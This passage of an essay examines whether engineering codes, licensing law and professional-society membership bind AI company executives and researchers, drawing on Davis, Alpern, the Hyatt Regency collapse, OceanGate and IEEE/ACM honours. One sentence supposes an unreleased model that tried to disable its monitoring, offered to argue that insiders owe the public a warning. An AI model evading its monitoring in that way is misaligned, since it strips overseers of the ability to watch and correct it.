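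Candour still matters a great deal, because legislators cannot set a limit on a risk that nobody has told them about. But telling people about a danger does not mean they have consented to it, especially when most of them cannot opt out. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that give such warnings. The public could reasonably ask for evidence that the benefits justify the risk, and for a say in whether to take it.

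Parnas disclosed his judgment and withdrew, but his resignation is an imperfect model for a chief executive. He was one adviser among several, and the United States went on spending heavily on missile defence. Unlike Parnas, the head of an AI company can halt a project. If she resigns instead, the decision may pass to someone less worried about the risk.

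## Whether a code can bind a person who never agreed to it

The executive who put the risk of catastrophe at 15% could answer most criticisms based on the codes by saying that she never agreed to any of them. Without a licence or a membership, she could have only a moral duty to follow them, and whether she has one depends on where professional duties come from.

### Davis's convention

Michael Davis gave the best-known answer in a 1991 paper on Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who reversed his engineers' advice. The paper grew out of the teaching module by Luegenbiehl and Davis. Its argument runs as follows:

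1. A code of ethics is a convention among people in one occupation who want to serve a shared ideal. For engineers, the ideal is roughly the efficient production of safe and useful things.
2. Every engineer gains when other engineers follow the convention. The lifts she rides in are safer, and she can refuse a dangerous order more easily because her replacement would refuse it too.
3. Someone who takes these gains without following the convention treats the other engineers unfairly.
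4. Anyone who practises as an engineer takes the gains.
5. So the code binds anyone who practises as an engineer, whether or not they promised to follow it.

Luegenbiehl and Davis compare Lund's duty to a "contract implied in law", an obligation that someone has because she chose to act in a way that benefited her and fairness requires something in return. They reject two simpler explanations. They argue that the duty could not rest on a promise, because Lund would have had it whether or not he had joined a professional society. It could not rest on the authority of the wider society either, because no law holds all engineers to their profession's code, and laws can be immoral, as those recognising slavery were.

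They imagine Lund telling his boss, Jerald Mason, that if he wanted a vice president who thought like a manager, he should not have hired an engineer. Mason might reply that safety matters a lot, but so do their jobs and Thiokol's future. They argue that Lund could not rely on that reasoning because he could not accept it from other engineers. If every engineer could put an employer's future ahead of the public's safety, the code would protect nobody, including Lund himself when he flew on an airliner.

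Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, objected to arguments of this kind in 1974. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and each take a day to entertain the street. You enjoy listening but never asked for it. Nozick thought you would not owe them a day of your time when your turn came, because people cannot put you in their debt just by giving you things. An AI executive could likewise argue that benefiting from engineers' good conduct does not bind them to the engineers' code.

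Davis can reply that engineers do more than passively receive benefits. In the encyclopedia entry *ethics and engineering*, Davis notes that the profession never accepts "I didn't promise" as a defence, because people commit themselves to the code by claiming to be engineers. This argument works well against Lund, whose approval mattered that night because he was the company's senior engineer. It does not work against someone who has never claimed to be an engineer and gains nothing from the title.

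The argument also requires a convention that engineers follow. Luegenbiehl and Davis treat the Thiokol engineers' advice against launching as evidence of one, but those engineers may have given it only because they cared about the astronauts. Interviews provide better evidence. In *Learning to Teach Engineering Ethics*, Davis (2024) recalls that he and his colleagues interviewed thirty engineers and thirty managers, and that engineers seemed to have the final word on safety at every company. Byrne's (2000) review of Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer* adds that the engineers in the study were not conscious of codes but did stress safety. That fits Davis's theory, since people can follow a convention without having read it, as they do when they queue. But the study covered only ten firms around Chicago, and people may describe their workplace generously to a researcher.

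### Special knowledge

Suppose a geologist notices that the slope above a campsite is about to give way. She should warn the campers, even if she is on holiday and no code mentions campsites. They cannot protect themselves from a danger they cannot see, and she can warn them with very little effort.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review gave a similar reason for engineers' duties in Case 90-5, *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety* (1990), about the engineer whom a landlord's lawyer told to keep quiet. The board traced the duty to protect the public partly to engineers' technical knowledge, which is "superior to that of the lay public". The argument is that only experts can see some dangers, and anyone who can warn people of a serious danger without unreasonable burden should do so. Experts therefore owe the public a warning about the dangers that only they can see, whether or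 not they have joined or signed anything.

The main objection is that this duty is too weak to replace a code. *Social Responsibility for Public Safety*, a teaching essay, takes two conditions for a duty to prevent harm from the philosopher John Whelan. You must have good reason to believe you can prevent the danger with little sacrifice, and no good reason to believe someone else can prevent it if you don't. An AI researcher might say that neither condition holds, because he could lose his career and a great deal of equity by speaking out, and Geoffrey Hinton and others have already warned the public.

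But Hinton cannot warn anyone about a test result he has never seen. If only twenty people know that an unreleased model tried to disable its monitoring, those twenty cannot leave the warning to others. The condition about personal sacrifice also seems too lenient when the danger is large. Someone might reasonably refuse to give up a career to spare a stranger a broken leg, but that refusal would be hard to defend if a city were at risk.

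Experts may also know how little anyone understands about a danger. *Engineering Responsibility for Hazardous Technologies*, a 1987 paper, argued that engineers should tell the public about the limits of the scientific knowledge behind their judgments. An AI company's staff could owe the public such a warning even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

### The bargain

The board's second reason in Case 90-5 was that the state licenses engineers, who therefore have a duty to practise in a way that serves the state and its citizens. On this view, society gives engineers privileges, such as the sole right to do certain work and a large say in setting their own standards. Anyone who accepts these privileges owes society protection in return.

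The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* explains why society might want such a bargain. Most people cannot tell whether a bridge is safe, so they have to trust the engineers who designed and inspected it, and trust the profession to hold its members accountable.

Probably no one made this bargain. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Professional Codes as Social Contracts* (2019), a legitimate contract needs free consent and an exchange that benefits both sides. But *A social contract theory critique of professional codes of ethics* (2004) points out that members of a profession usually write its code without representatives of the public, even though it affects outsiders. Luegenbiehl and Davis add that the public cares little which code engineers adopt, and had no reason to want the early rules that stopped engineers from taking work from one another.

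Even if the bargain is real, it seems to leave out people who received neither a licence nor the status of an engineer. An AI executive could say that she has no obligation to the state because it gave her nothing.

Governments leave plenty of businesses largely alone without asking for anything in return. It is therefore not enough to argue that AI companies have received privileges of another kind because legislators treat their leaders as experts and have let them write many of their own safety rules. An exchange does occur if a company tells legislators that it needs no regulator because it will test its own models and hold back the dangerous ones, and the legislators agree. The company then owes the public what it offered, but that duty comes from the offer and not from an engineering code.

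A better reply is that lacking a licence does not cancel a duty that comes from the danger a person poses. A man who performs surgery without a licence has made no bargain with society, but he still owes his patient at least as much care as a licensed surgeon would, and he should probably stop operating. At most, then, the bargain adds to the duties of licensed engineers, and the executive still has whatever duties the other arguments give her.

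### Ladd's view

John Ladd thought that the whole search for a professional code was a confusion. In an essay from 1980 he argued roughly as follows:

1. People arrive at ethical principles through reflection and argument. No association can settle them by decree.
2. A code is a set of rules that an association adopts, often with penalties attached.
3. So adopting a code cannot make anything morally right or wrong. A code with penalties is closer to law than to ethics.
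4. Professionals therefore have the duties that ordinary morality gives to anyone in their position.

Ladd also worried that codes make professionals complacent, because someone who has broken no rule may feel that nobody can ask any more of them.

One objection is that decrees sometimes change what people morally ought to do. There is nothing wrong with driving on the left until a country decides that everyone must drive on the right, after which driving on the left could kill someone. Similarly, if building owners rely on lift manufacturers to report faults, a manufacturer's silence is more dangerous than it would be if owners did their own testing.

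Ladd could answer that the duty not to endanger people existed before the decree, which only changed what the duty requires. That seems correct, but it brings his view much closer to Davis's, whose argument also depends on fairness, an ordinary moral principle that no engineering society invented.

The remaining disagreement is over how much a code adds. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, a National Academies workshop paper, observes that nobody learns in kindergarten how to fulfil professional responsibilities, because they require judgments that only people with the relevant knowledge can make. A decent person who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model may not know whether to go first to a manager, a regulator or a newspaper. NSPE's board has worked through many questions like that. Even someone the code doesn't bind can use it as advice from people with long experience, and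 would be foolish to ignore it.

Byrne also thinks engineers have moral duties beyond those in their codes, and he accuses Davis of assuming that a professional's ethical duties end with what the profession clearly demands. For example, Davis thought we should not blame engineers for the social effects of labour-saving devices "about which they can only guess", because society should deal with those effects. An AI developer could say the same about mass unemployment. Byrne's accusation is not quite fair, since Luegenbiehl and Davis say that people have responsibilities beyond their profession and cannot escape blame by showing that their profession told them what to do. But Davis says much less about those wider responsibilities, and they matter most for people outside the profession.

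### Alpern's principle

In 1983 Kenneth Alpern, another philosopher, tried to work out how much ordinary morality demands of engineers, without relying on a code. He started from the principle that everyone should take due care not to contribute to serious harm to others. Due care includes finding out what harm your actions might cause, taking precautions, and being willing to make sacrifices to reduce the risk.

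Alpern then argued that people must take more care when they could contribute to greater harm, and when their part in causing it would be more critical. For example, a bus driver must be more careful to get enough sleep than a cyclist. Engineers can contribute to very great harm, so they should be ready to make greater sacrifices than most people, even if their careers suffer somewhat.

Engineers often object that managers make the decisions. Alpern replied that engineers also have some control, because a dangerous product depends on them to design it and submit the design. If they had refused, the manager would have had nothing to approve. A harder objection is that engineers would have to be heroes to refuse. Alpern thought society could reduce the sacrifice through regulation, legal remedies and professional organisations willing to censure, boycott or strike. Where none of these exist,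 his principle is very demanding. However, people who build dangerous things have usually chosen that work over other work they could have done.

Alpern's principle is especially demanding when the risk is catastrophic. Suppose one researcher's work raises the chance of an event that would kill eight billion people by one in a billion. The expected toll is eight deaths, which we would consider very serious if a bus driver caused them. If her work instead lowered the risk by that much, it would save eight lives in expectation, and many people at AI companies believe that their work does lower the risk. The principle does not show that they are wrong, but it requires them to check with unusual care.

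### Whether a manager leaves the profession

When Mason asked Lund to put on his management hat, he implied that an engineer could temporarily leave the profession. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that Mason, an engineer himself, had just re-examined the O-ring evidence, so he was still using technical knowledge. This counts against the view that Lund had simply changed jobs, from an engineer who deals with things to a manager who deals with people. Mason wanted Lund to change how much weight he gave safety relative to everything else.

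Some people defend this as a division of labour, in which managers look after the company's finances and engineers look after the public. *Social Responsibility for Public Safety* quotes a writer who objects that this defence assumes the duties attached to a role are worth having, which moral theory ought to question. The division might work if engineers made the final decisions on safety, but it fails if the person making them can stop acting as an engineer whenever safety becomes expensive.

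Richard De George's work also supports this conclusion, perhaps against his intentions. In an account of his own teaching career, Davis reports that De George argued that engineers should do what their managers told them, and that managers told them too little for them to notice most ethical issues. If managers do know more, then by the argument from special knowledge they have the heavier duty.

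The codes also continue to apply to engineers who become managers. NSPE's note on business form covers engineers who set company policy as well as those who carry it out. Its "cloak" rule also covers association with a "nonengineer", so an engineer at an AI company could not excuse an unethical act by pointing to a chief executive who studied physics rather than engineering.

The joint code for software engineers lists managers, supervisors and policy makers among the people whose decisions it covers, and it forbids managers to ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code. But it covers them as professional software engineers, and a lawyer who runs a company's policy team is probably not one.

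ACM's section on leadership is broader, counting as a leader any member of an organisation who has influence or managerial responsibilities. It gives leaders a heightened responsibility for the code's principles and condemns those who design processes that tend to enable violations. An example would be a chief executive who sets release dates too tight for anyone to finish the safety tests, even if she never told anyone to skip a test. *Michael McFarland's Response to Practitioner on "Occidental Engineering"* adds that a company's rules and rewards strongly influence how employees behave, and that the people who shape them, often engineers and managers, bear some responsibility for the results.

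### Whether AI development is engineering

Davis's argument applies to people who practise as engineers, and he defines engineering narrowly. Byrne reports that Davis excludes software engineers, partly because their code differs too much from other engineers' codes. Davis also stresses that engineers train in the physical sciences and design physical systems, while software engineers need not. When he repeated this view in ACM's magazine in 2011, readers objected in letters published as *Software engineering is engineering* (2012). One reader wrote that anything they could do in software they could also do in hardware, "even gears and motors".

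Machine learning is further still from engineering as Davis describes it. Engineers try to build things whose behaviour they can predict, whereas AI developers train a model and then test it to find out what it does. This could be seen as something other than engineering, or as engineering done to a low standard. It would be perverse if developers could escape engineers' duties by failing to meet engineers' standards, so whether they have those duties should not depend much on whether their work is called engineering.

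Davis does consider software engineering a profession with its own code. Much AI development is software development, so his argument could bind AI developers through that code if they follow a shared practice of putting the public first. Jacob Coxon's account gives reason to doubt that they do. He says Anthropic's staff were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful. People in that position cannot count on one another as Davis's engineers can. If Coxon is right, Davis's theory gives AI developers a good reason to create a convention of restraint, but it does not yet imply that a developer who acts without restraint is being unfair to the others.

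### Four people at an AI company

Suppose none of the four people below has a licence or belongs to a professional society.

| Person | Davis's convention | Special knowledge | The bargain | Ordinary morality, with Alpern's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive trained in physics | Only if she trades on an engineer's authority | Yes | Only for what the company offered | Yes, very strongly |
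| Chief executive with no degree | Only if he trades on an engineer's authority | Yes, through his staff | Only for what the company offered | Yes, very strongly |
| Machine-learning researcher | Yes, if AI developers have a working convention | Yes, very strongly | No | Yes |
| Head of policy | Probably not | Yes, about what the company knows | Only for what the company offered | Yes, more than one might expect |

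The physicist has never claimed to be an engineer, but if she assures a Senate committee that a model is safe, she is making the kind of judgment engineers make and asking for the trust people give them. It would be fair to hold her then to an engineer's standard of care and honesty, although this extends Davis's argument beyond people who claim the title. The other arguments apply to her without this extension, because she can read the test results and stop the release.

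The chief executive without a degree can reasonably rely on his scientists up to a point, since nobody can check everything. But due care includes finding out what harm you might cause, so he has to ask them hard questions and listen to unwelcome answers. He has as much power to release a dangerous model as the physicist does, and Alpern's principle requires the same care of him even though he didn't finish university.

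The researcher knows the model best but has the least authority over its release. His duty to warn is therefore about as strong as the executives', while his duty to prevent the release is weaker. He still has some duty to prevent it, because he can refuse to do the work or to sign a safety assessment he doesn't believe.

Engineering ethics is relevant to the head of policy, even though she has never trained a model and may have a law degree. She may not understand the test results in detail, but she knows what the company's scientists believe and what its lobbyists have told legislators, so she may be one of the few people who could notice if the two don't match. If she persuades a legislature to drop a testing requirement that would have caught a dangerous model, she has also contributed more to the danger than most of the company's engineers. Because everyone expects advocates to present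 one side, her role as an advocate would excuse her for making the company's best case, but not for letting legislators believe that its scientists are less worried than they are.

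## Whether engineering licensing law reaches AI companies

The head of an AI company may have strong moral duties to the public even if she has never signed anything. But a state licensing board can enforce a duty against her only if the law counts her company's work as engineering and no exemption covers it.

### What counts as practising engineering

Each US state has its own definition of engineering, but many draw on the same template. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) would make it illegal to practise engineering without a licence. Its definition has roughly four parts:

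1. The person performs a service or creative work.
2. The work requires engineering education, training and experience.
3. The work applies engineering principles and data to engineering activities, such as designing products, machines, processes or systems.
4. Those activities could affect the public's health, safety or welfare.

Building an AI model is creative work, and a model is a product or a system in the ordinary sense of those words. The definition requires only a potential effect on the public, and a company whose chief executive has talked of a 25% chance of disaster would find it hard to deny one.

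It is much less clear that the work requires an engineering education. A company could point out that physicists, mathematicians and people without degrees have built leading models. But the *Texas Engineering Practice Act* covers work "the adequate performance of which requires engineering education, training, and experience", which can include work that people without that training do badly. If making a powerful model safe takes habits that engineers learn, such as working out how a system could fail before building it, then staff without those habits may be doing the job inadequately. A board that argued this would have to explain what adequate AI development is, and engineering schools have no agreed answer to teach.

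Texas separately exempts scientists, including physicists, who do research in the physical or natural sciences. The exemption probably wouldn't cover a physicist who runs an AI company, because training a commercial chatbot is hardly research in those sciences.

California matters more than Texas because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Under the state's *Professional Engineers Act* (2025), published by its licensing board, only civil, electrical and mechanical engineers need a licence to practise. Electrical engineering covers the generation, transmission and use of electrical energy, including the design of circuits. Training a large model uses a huge amount of electricity, but that doesn't make it electrical engineering. Most of what a Californian AI company does therefore probably falls outside the licensing requirement, even without an exemption.

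### The industrial exemption

An AI company in Texas might not need an engineering licence even if its work counts as engineering. The state's industrial exemption covers companies and their full-time employees when they research, develop, design or produce the company's own products, explicitly including computer software. It applies only if the company does not offer engineering services to the public. Anyone who uses the exemption while claiming to be legally qualified as an engineer loses it for ten years.

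California's exemption expressly covers "research and development" corporations, including their consultants and contract staff, but it does not cover civil engineering. A civil engineer who designs the foundations of an AI company's data centre will therefore generally need a licence, while the people who train the company's models will not.

The NCEES template has no industrial exemption. It lets unlicensed employees do engineering only if a licensed engineer is in responsible charge, which means "direct control and personal supervision", and it doesn't let them make the final design decisions. But according to Machine Design, a trade magazine, every state except Oklahoma and Arkansas has some form of licensing exemption.

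| | NCEES template | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that needs a licence | Any engineering that could affect the public | Any work that needs engineering training to do adequately | Civil, electrical and mechanical engineering |
| Exemption for a company's own products | None | Yes, including software | Yes, except for civil engineering |
| Restricted titles | Any that imply a licence | Any kind of "engineer" | A list that omits "software engineer" |

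Nobody seems to have an exact count of engineers who work without a licence. A post on ASCE's online forum, *unlicensed engineers working for licensure exemption organizations*, suggests that up to 80% of American engineers work in settings where codes of ethics often don't apply or are weak. Older licensing figures fit that reasonably well. About 30% of practising engineers had a licence in 1978, and in 2001 about 40% of civil engineers and 10% of electrical engineers had one. The unlicensed share is probably about 80% across all fields and must be higher in software.

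According to William Bracken, writing for Florida's licensing board, the rationale for the exemption was that industry thought licences unnecessary where a firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence. On this view, the state protects the public by licensing engineers who sell their services directly, and by relying on safety standards and product liability for goods that companies make.

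This works tolerably well for lifts, which have detailed standards and manufacturers that an injured passenger can sue. It works badly for catastrophic risk from AI, because no agreed standard exists, nobody could sue if AI killed everyone, and even if there were survivors, a company could not pay damages that far exceed its assets.

Engineering societies disagree about the exemption. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* calls for abolishing it and licensing every engineer in responsible charge of work that could affect the public. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported keeping it, partly because engineers who work in several states have trouble getting each state to recognise their licence. It said it would reconsider if most licensing boards adopted a simpler system. This problem would be especially severe for AI companies, because a new model is usually available in every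 state on the day of its release.

Legislatures can also remove an exemption for a particular industry. California generally exempts utilities but requires a licensed engineer to approve engineering work at their nuclear plants. The Texas licensing board may not need a new law, because the existing statute lets it require, by rule, that a licensed engineer design and seal certain manufactured products if that is necessary for public safety. The section granting that power still appears in the board's handbook, TBPELS's *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026). An AI company would probably argue in court that a model is not a "manufactured product", though the statute's inclusion of software would make that difficult. The board would also have to find engineers competent to seal a model.

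### What a board can do: the Hyatt Regency

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. Judge Smith's opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) explains what went wrong and who was held responsible.

In the original design, six long steel rods hung from the roof and supported two walkways, one on the fourth floor and one directly below it on the second, each attached to the rods separately. The steel fabricator found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of rods, one holding the fourth-floor walkway and another hanging the second-floor walkway from the fourth. This doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections, which had not met the city's building code even before the change.

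Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change without doing the necessary calculations. When a technician at his firm asked about it, he said it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". His boss, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the structural drawings without reviewing a crucial one or making sure anyone else had.

They had a second chance to check the design when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid the firm extra to review all of it. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

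Missouri's board filed its complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, an administrative commission found Duncan guilty of gross negligence and misconduct. It found Gillum responsible for his own failures and, because he had sealed the drawings, for Duncan's. The board voted unanimously on 22 January 1986 to revoke both men's licences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*. It also revoked the firm's authority to practise, and the courts upheld all three revocations. Two years later Gillum gave up his registration in Wisconsin under an order of the Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988).

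The seal made it hard to shift the blame. Paul Munger, who chaired the Missouri board, said responsibility at the Hyatt "was delegated" but "not really picked up", according to ENR's *Paul Munger, Hyatt Walkway Collapse Investigator and Design License Arbiter, Dies*. Gillum could not use this delegation as a defence, because sealing the drawings meant accepting responsibility for them. Nobody at an AI company has to put a personal seal on a model before its release. If a model caused a disaster, the chief executive could say she relied on her safety team, and the team could say it only gave advice.

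But Duncan and Gillum were already licensed when they made these mistakes, and their licences did not prevent the collapse. This weakens the argument in the Machine Design article that Boeing could well have prevented the two 737 MAX crashes by putting licensed engineers in charge of the design. Licensed engineers might have helped, but a licence does not ensure that an engineer does the calculations. Punishment also came four and a half years after the collapse. That delay is acceptable if the aim is to make other engineers more careful on later projects, but punishment would be useless after a catastrophe that nobody could undo.

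### The attempt to license software engineers

In June 1998, the Texas engineering licensing board recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering and set licensing criteria for it. The board also asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, which were already working together to develop software engineering as a profession, to help with an exam.

ACM refused, and its council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not solve the problem of unreliable software. In June 2000 it left the joint committee because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM explained in its magazine, Communications of the ACM, that candidates would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, leaving less time for more relevant ones. It also feared that the public would take a licence as a guarantee that its holder could produce dependable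 software, though the field knew too little to guarantee that.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on licensing, gave further reasons against it in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). Boards typically updated their exams every three years, which was too slow for computing. The exams had to be multiple choice because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, and the task force doubted that multiple-choice questions could test skill with safety-critical software. Licensing might also expose programmers to malpractice suits, and so let juries and insurers decide what good practice was.

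The critics' strongest argument against licensing software engineers was that nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software would be exempt, because they worked for companies or the government. The requirement would have covered consultants and teachers but not, for example, company employees who programmed pacemakers.

Supporters of licensing software engineers went ahead without ACM. NSPE, the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA developed a national exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES first offered the exam in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it after five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019.

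The low turnout shows that voluntary licensing was a bad idea, but not that licensing itself was. Few programmers will study for an eight-hour exam to get permission for something they can already do legally. ACM's argument about knowledge is stronger, and it applies even more to AI. An exam question about how much weight a steel beam will hold has a right answer, but nobody could yet write a question about how to keep a superintelligent system under control and mark the answers with confidence.

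If, as ACM argues, the field knows too little to certify anyone as competent to build a dangerous system, that is also a reason to worry about people building one without certification.

### Who may call themselves an engineer

Boards also regulate the use of the title "engineer", so people who are exempt from the licensing requirement might break the law by calling themselves engineers, even if they can legally do the work. Texas law reserves all professional use of the word for licence holders, though exempt companies have some freedom to use it in practice.

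Alberta's regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta, relied on such a rule when it went to court to stop Jobber, an Edmonton company that makes software for small businesses, from calling unlicensed employees "software engineers". In November 2023 a judge refused the request. He found that the employees were not practising engineering as the law defined it, and that there was no sign of harm to the public. By the end of that year the provincial legislature had changed the law so that anyone could use the title.

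In the United States, engineering licensing boards have come into conflict with the First Amendment. Mats Järlström, who had an electrical engineering degree from Sweden but no American licence, became interested in traffic lights after a camera caught his wife running a red light in Beaverton, Oregon. He worked out that the standard formula for the length of a yellow light did not allow for drivers who slow down to turn. He sent his analysis to officials, including the state engineering board, and described himself as an engineer. The board investigated him for about two years and fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence.

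Järlström sued, and the state conceded that it had violated his right to free speech. In December 2018 a federal magistrate judge went further and struck down Oregon's restriction on using the word "engineer" by itself, because many people use it truthfully without claiming a licence. Oregon could still reserve "professional engineer" for licence holders. Järlström's argument about traffic lights also persuaded the Institute of Transportation Engineers, which changed its recommended formula in 2020 to allow for turning drivers.

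Later rulings have mostly limited the boards further. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled that Mississippi's board could not stop a chain of garages from trading as "Tire Engineers", which casts some doubt on whether all of Texas's own title rule would survive a challenge. In 2023 a federal judge in North Carolina ruled for Wayne Nutt, a retired chemical engineer whom the state's board had warned over his expert testimony about a drainage system. Nutt had never needed a licence because he had spent his career under the industrial exemption. But in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina upheld the state's rule that a drone pilot needed a surveyor's licence to sell certain aerial maps, because it considered that the rule regulated professional conduct.

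These rulings make title laws a poor way to reach AI companies, which could avoid the laws anyway by using other job titles. Anthropic and OpenAI both call many of their researchers "member of technical staff". The rulings also weaken Michael Davis's argument that people commit themselves to the code by claiming to be engineers, because that claim commits them to less if anyone may call themselves an engineer.

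However, the same rulings help people who want to warn the public. An AI researcher without a licence can publish a technical criticism of a model, or testify about one, with much less fear that a licensing board will fine him for it.

### NSPE's proposal for AI

NSPE thinks the law should cover AI directly. Its *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) held that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE has since added people who deploy such systems. Both "oversee" and "deploy" could describe what a chief executive does, even one who didn't study engineering.

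The statement leaves open whether NSPE wants all of these people to hold a licence or only to behave as though they did. In its discussion, NSPE refers to licensing AI engineers, but it says that other technical staff should meet the same professional and ethical standards, which is a weaker requirement.

The word "direct" is also a problem. NSPE singles out energy, water, healthcare, transport and infrastructure, so it seems to have in mind an AI system that runs a water plant or reads X-rays. A general-purpose model that could help someone make a virus endangers the public only through what that person does with it, so its developer could say the impact is indirect, even if the model is far more dangerous than a system that runs a water plant.

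NSPE made a more specific proposal to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which had suggested that federal agencies rely on voluntary standards for AI. NSPE objected that developers could then ignore the public's safety. It recommended independent checks, with a professional engineer in responsible charge of evaluating the risks. Like Gillum, that engineer would have their name on the document and could lose their licence over it. Such engineers would be hard to find, because licensed engineers may work only within their competence, few of them have trained or tested a large AI model, and the one national exam in software no longer exists. NSPE also has an interest in the proposal, since its members would get the work.

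No state appears to have acted on NSPE's position. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models gives companies duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, but it does not require anyone to hold a licence. Proposals for separate licences for AI engineers have not become law either.

### OceanGate

OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, shows what can happen when a technically trained chief executive works outside all of these rules. Its founder, Stockton Rush, had a degree in aerospace engineering from Princeton. He built a submersible, Titan, with a hull made largely of carbon fibre. Other designers avoided this material for deep dives with people on board because repeated pressure can damage it in ways that are hard to see.

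In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a report that listed safety problems and objected that nobody had properly scanned the hull for flaws. The company fired him. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, and OceanGate sued him. He dropped his complaint within a year.

That March, more than three dozen submersible specialists signed a letter to Rush. They warned that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have results ranging from minor to catastrophic, and asked him to have an independent body oversee tests of the prototype. Such bodies, called classification societies, check the design and construction of ships and submersibles. Rush thought these societies held back innovation, and he never had Titan classed.

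On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on its way to the wreck, killing Rush and the four others on board. The US Coast Guard's report, published in August 2025, concluded that the deaths were preventable. It blamed inadequate design, testing and maintenance, a workplace where staff feared being fired for raising concerns, and weak regulation of new kinds of submersible. It also found that OceanGate had used intimidation and its reputation for scientific work to avoid regulators' scrutiny. If Rush had survived, the investigators would have recommended that prosecutors consider criminal charges against him.

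Engineering licensing law played almost no part in the OceanGate case. Rush is not known to have held a licence. Washington State, where OceanGate was based, exempts people who do engineering for their own employer, and the fatal dive took place in international waters. Lochridge and the specialists therefore had no licensing board with the power to stop Rush from diving.

The specialists asked for an independent check of the submersible before it carried passengers, which would have been more useful than requiring Rush to hold a licence. A licence requirement would have given his critics somewhere to complain, but he had already ignored an employee and most of the experts in his field, and Missouri's board took almost two years after its formal complaint to revoke Gillum's licence. A rule against selling dives until an inspector has approved the hull works regardless of what the chief executive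 studied or how reckless they are.

The same is probably true of AI. If the chief executive needed a licence, a licensing board could punish them, but requiring independent approval before a dangerous model is trained or released would do more to prevent the harm. The two can work together if the approval requires the signature of a licensed engineer who can refuse without losing their job.

AI companies are harder to inspect than OceanGate was. Specialists knew which tests a deep-sea hull should pass, but AI researchers are still working out which tests would show that a model is safe. Titan's passengers had signed waivers that mentioned death, and they could have stayed on the ship, but most people have no such choice with AI.

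## Which AI leaders society membership covers, and how societies discipline members

Licensing boards have little authority over AI executives, but a few executives have ties to professional societies. At least two of the best known, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, seem to have become subject to IEEE's code by accepting an honour.

### Whom the codes cover

IEEE's code covers honorary members as well as people who apply to join and pay dues. The bylaws published by IEEE (2022), which include revisions up to April 2021, require members "in any grade" to follow the code, and honorary member is one of the seven grades. IEEE's board gives this grade to outsiders for "meritorious service to humanity" in the society's fields. Honorary members pay no dues and cannot hold office, but they otherwise have full membership rights.

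ACM's code binds its members and the members of its special interest groups. ACM also gives prizes that are not grades of membership, including the Turing Award, the most prestigious in computing. On its awards site, ACM says it "expects individuals it honors to abide by" the code. This expectation is weaker than a member's duty because the winner has not promised to follow the code.

ACM's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, for the year to June 2024, lists a continuing project to explore applying the code to non-members. ACM's harassment policy already covers non-members at its events, according to SIGCHI, its special interest group for human-computer interaction. ACM can enforce that policy by banning a harasser from the next conference, but it has no similar way to stop a non-member from hiding a danger at work.

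### Huang and Musk

Huang runs NVIDIA, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models. IEEE Region 10's *Jensen Huang Named 2026 IEEE Medal of Honor Recipient* (2026) mentions that he had also recently become an honorary member. The medal alone would not have brought him under the code, but IEEE automatically recommends medal winners who are not members for honorary membership, according to Florida State University's *IEEE*, a guide to the honour.

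IEEE gave Musk honorary membership for his work on space technology and clean energy, among other things (IEEE, 2015). TechCentral, a South African news site, reported that IEEE had awarded it 42 times since 1981 and that it lasts for life. Unless Musk has resigned or IEEE has removed him, he is still a member.

So both men appear to have the same formal duty as any other member to disclose dangers promptly. When Musk accepted the honour, the code already included the disclosure clause but not yet the promise to hold safety paramount.

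Ordinary applicants agree to the code when they join, but an honorary member may accept the title without ever seeing the bylaws. I think both men still have a duty to follow the code, because they were free to decline and the rules were public. IEEE would be entitled to hear a complaint against either of them, but it would be an exaggeration to say they had broken their word unless someone at IEEE had pointed out what they were agreeing to.

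### Researchers and other leaders

Jeff Dean, who has led much of Google's AI research, became an ACM fellow in 2009. Fellow is ACM's highest grade of membership, so he must have been a member then, and the code binds him today if he is still a member.

The fellows ACM named for 2023 included the "godfathers of AI", a nickname usually given to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Candidates for fellow need at least five years of professional membership in the previous ten, so their connection to ACM goes beyond the award. Hinton and Bengio would probably speak publicly about AI safety even without a code. News items on ACM's *E. Allen Emerson* page report Bengio's call for "much stronger safety tests" of an OpenAI model, and a joint appeal by AI pioneers for protections against catastrophic risks.

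ACM's expectations also apply to at least one company board member. John Hennessy, who became chair of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2018, shared the 2017 Turing Award for his work on computer processors.

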